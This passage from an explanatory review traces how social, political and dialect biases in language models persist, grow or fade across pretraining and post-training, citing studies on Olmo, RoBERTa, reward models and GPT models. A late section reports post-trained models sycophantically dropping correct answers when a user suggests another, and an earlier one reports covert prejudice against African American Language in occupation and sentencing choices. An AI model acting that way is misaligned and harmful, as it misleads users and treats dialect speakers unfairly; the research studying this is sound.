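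They then fine-tuned four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech. The table gives each classifier's score, out of 100, on posts about different groups.

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
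| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against minorities, and right-leaning versions at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people support the first claim. The second is weaker, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hate against men. Nearly all the differences between left- and right-leaning versions are under three points, and the paper gives no margins of error for individual groups.

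The design is strong because only the partisan text differed between the four classifiers. It shows that a little of the slant from pretraining can survive fine-tuning on neutral examples. This agrees with Steed and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning data usually have the larger effect. The slant mattered somewhat more on a second task, detecting false news stories, where the original RoBERTa scored 88.8 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 86.0. Left-leaning versions flagged more of the false stories from right-leaning outlets and fewer of those from left-leaning outlets, while right-leaning versions did the reverse.

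### Women's share of occupations

Chatbots write text instead of choosing labels, so their skews can change in more ways. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues followed a gender skew through the training stages of the first Olmo model, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 Dolma documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Then they had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than three million texts about people in those jobs.

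Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, 84.8%. The table gives the average distance from an even split in percentage points, so a 75–25 split would score 25.

| Occupations | Corpus | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
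| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Protective services | 29 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |

The corpus under-represented women in most occupations, while the final model over-represented them. The two have the same overall score because the measure records only the distance from an even split, not its direction. The matching scores therefore do not show that post-training merely undid the base model's changes.

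Thaler and colleagues report that the base model amplified the corpus's skew from 25 to 35 points. Some of that increase may come from their counting method, because they discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words but had no such rule for the corpus. If every text mentioned two people, each independently a man 75% of the time, both would be men in 56% of texts and both would be women in 6%. Discarding the mixed texts would leave a set that is 90% male. Most of the generated texts probably mention one person, so the real distortion is likely smaller, but it would still make the amplification look larger than it is.

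The reversal after post-training is harder to explain from the data, because the post-training text also leaned male. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near job titles were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. But preference training responds to the difference between accepted and rejected answers, not to their average. The rejected answers were more male, so moving away from them meant writing about women more often. This could explain the change in the last column, but not the earlier one.

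Part of the change between those columns may also come from the wording of the prompts. The researchers gave the base model unfinished sentences because it could not answer questions coherently, but they gave the post-trained models questions. Changing the sampling settings made almost no difference.

Post-training raised women's share in most occupations, but raised it least in manual jobs such as construction and repair. In the formula, b is the large general shift towards women, and a is how much of the original ranking of jobs remained, which was only part of it.

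### Political content along Olmo 3's stages

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) made a similar inventory for politics. They took large samples of the training text from each stage of Olmo 3 and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Documents with a political leaning made up about 5.4% of the pretraining corpora they studied and 2.5% of the post-training data.

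| Stage of Olmo 3 | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining corpus | 1.77 |
| Smaller, more selective corpus used late in pretraining | 1.66 |
| Example answers | 6.28 |
| Preference data | 4.46 |

The large jump at the example answers also appeared in an earlier analysis of Olmo 2 with a different labelling model, where the four ratios were about 2.8, 3.1, 11.8 and 6.3. The ratios may understate the lean, because on a test set of news articles, each labelling model found only about half of the left-leaning articles but roughly 70% of the right-leaning ones. Both models labelled most of the articles they missed as neutral.

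The researchers also counted pages from news outlets with a known slant, a check that did not depend on the labels. In the main corpus, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of documents and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. Their list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which weakens this confirmation.

One reason for the jump may be that many of the political example answers are careful replies to offensive requests. Their common topics included stereotypes, diversity and inclusion, with words such as "respect" and "harmful". A developer who wants a chatbot to politely decline to tell a racist joke would add such answers without intending to take a side, and a classifier that detects progressive language would label them left-leaning.

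Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with models' output on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, the environment, and law and order. For each issue, they measured how far the documents and the model's output supported or opposed a policy, then calculated the correlation between the two across all eight issues.

| Model | Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Main corpus | 0.92 |
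| Olmo 3 base | Late pretraining corpus | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average is 0.88. Only the Pythia figure could be due to chance, probably because that model gave so many unusable answers.

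The researchers say these correlations do not show that the data caused the models' views. The main obstacle is that the four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the same eight issues. A model's views would therefore match a corpus it had never read almost as well as its own. The stances in the example answers and preference data also pointed the same way, so a high correlation at each stage can't show which stage shaped the model. Correlation also measures only whether the issues come in a similar order, not whether the model is as partisan as its data. The comparison covers only eight issues, and nobody retrained Olmo on text with a different balance.

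The study also does not count preferred and rejected answers separately in the preference data. Suppose that 70% of the political answers raters preferred leaned left, as did 80% of those they rejected. Together they would contain three left-leaning answers for each right-leaning one, but training would push the model to the right. Thaler and colleagues counted preferred and rejected answers separately for gender and found that the two can differ in this way. Without separate counts for politics, the ratio of 4.46 describes the text the model saw during preference training, not the direction in which training pushed it.

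Olmo 3's base model already took the same side as the later versions on each issue, though weakly and inconsistently. Post-training probably strengthened this lean, as expected from the more one-sided data. But base models are bad at answering direct questions, so some of the apparent strengthening may come from the model learning to give a clear answer.

### Prejudice that appears only with the dialect

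Developers have worked hardest to remove open racism from chatbots. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked whether this work also removes prejudice that a model expresses without any mention of race. They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear the same person use two languages or dialects and then judge the speaker's character.

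In their version, a model reads a text in African American Language (AAL) or White Mainstream English and predicts adjectives for the writer. One text begins "I be so happy" in AAL and "I am so happy" in White Mainstream English. The prompt never states the writer's race. The researchers call these associations covert stereotypes and compare them with the overt stereotypes a model gives when the prompt names African Americans. They tested 12 models from five families. The table lists the five strongest adjectives for three of the families.

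| Model | Asked about African Americans | Shown text in AAL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

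The adjectives came from studies of Americans' stereotypes conducted since 1933. The models' covert stereotypes most closely matched those in the oldest study and were more negative than those in any of the studies. Individual features of AAL, such as habitual "be" and the dropped copula, were enough to produce the effect, and texts with more of them produced a stronger one. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or against any departure from standard English could explain the results, and found that neither could.

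The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched AAL writers with less prestigious occupations, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAL.

Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that such training widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, because it improves what a model says about African Americans but leaves its reaction to their dialect largely unchanged. The adjective lists alone can't establish this, since the newer models were also much larger and learned from different text. The lists do show that OpenAI's changes between GPT-2 and GPT-4 replaced every overt adjective on GPT-2's list but left the covert list entirely negative. These models are several generations old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

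A likely explanation is that raters in preference training compare answers to the same prompt. They can see and reject an answer that insults African Americans. But if a model recommends a cleaning job to someone who writes in AAL and an office job to someone who doesn't, the two answers belong to different prompts, so no rater sees them side by side. Each recommendation may look reasonable alone. The bias lies in the difference between them, so the raters' choices contain no signal against it.

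### Reward models that keep their base model's values

Preference training also depends on the reward model, which usually starts out as a finished language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much of that original model remains after training on raters' choices. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

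Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", more highly. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The same difference appeared between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, so it cannot have come from the raters.

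To find the source, the researchers ran the preference-training formula backwards. If a model's new probabilities are proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), then the reward that would turn one model into another is

r = β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant

This works for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. Very unlikely words can produce huge ratios, so Christian and colleagues weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. They calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models they tried. The base models differed in the same way before any post-training.

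The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs of answers. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then mostly stopped changing. Larger datasets narrowed it more, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

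That last pair does not isolate the effect of quantity, because the other team had used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA, and full training might have erased more of the base model's values. They also measured single words about general values, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" is not a prejudice against anyone. It is reasonable to guess that reward models also keep their base model's associations about dialects or groups, but the study does not test this.

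If reward models inherit a skew from their base model, it can reach the chatbot twice, through the model being trained and through the reward model that scores it. Suppose both come from the same base model, and the reward model adds a small bonus of γ ln π_ref for answers the base model found likely. The chatbot's probabilities then depend on π_ref^(1 + γ/β), the same form that a preference for typical text produces. With γ at 0.05 and β at 0.1, a 70% association in the base model would become 78%, even if the raters were neutral.

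### A bias that post-training creates

Some biases are barely present in a model before later training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a misleading cue makes a model abandon a correct answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as the user saying that the answer is C (a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with the user), an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had already chosen wrongly. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the answer the cue suggested when it was present.

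| Model family | Flips in the base model | Flips after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| Olmo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts make the contrast look larger than it is, because a model can flip only on questions it would otherwise get right, and base models get fewer right. Olmo 2's published stages allow a fairer comparison. Among questions the model got right without a cue, it flipped on 5.3% before post-training and on 57.7% after training on example answers. Later preference training changed the rate much less.

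Gupta and colleagues checked whether the base models already had the weakness in a hidden form. They looked for a direction in each model's internal numbers that separated the questions on which its post-trained version changed its answer from those on which it kept it. In the base models, this direction reflected little beyond the questions' difficulty. This bias was mostly absent until post-training, unlike the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues describe, which persisted even though the models' answers sounded polite.

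Qwen is the exception, and its developers may have introduced the bias during pretraining. They used post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model could have learned a chatbot's habits from that data. The researchers mention this possibility but could not test it.

Training on example answers teaches a model to use whatever the user provides, which is normally what people want. A model that learns this too broadly will also use a hint it should ignore. The experiment measured only single-letter answers without written reasoning, and its cues did not concern social groups. But the same habit could lead a model to repeat an opinion that developers had trained it not to volunteer, if the user states it first.

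### Which skews persist, grow or fade

Later training seems to reduce a skew mainly when its data contain a comparison that exposes it. Open insults fade because a rater can recognise one in a single answer. Olmo's habit of writing about men also faded, and even reversed, after training on pairs in which the rejected answers featured men more. Covert prejudice against AAL persists because exposing it requires comparing answers to two prompts in different dialects, and ordinary preference data don't pair such prompts.

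A skew can grow when later training data lean the same way. In the clearest case, Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing game, most of the dialect gap came from training on example answers. Olmo 3's political lean probably grew for the same reason, although the evidence is only a correlation.

It is less clear whether later training reverses or compounds the loss of AAL from a filtered corpus. Post-training could restore the dialect if the example answers contained enough of it, but they are mostly in White Mainstream English, and reward models often score AAL lower. This suggests that post-training compounds the loss. However, none of these studies followed a filter's effect through to a chatbot. Welbl and colleagues came closest with their filtered and unfiltered models, but they did not turn them into assistants. Giving both kinds of model the same post-training, then testing them on questions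 from AAL speakers, would show how much of the difference remains.
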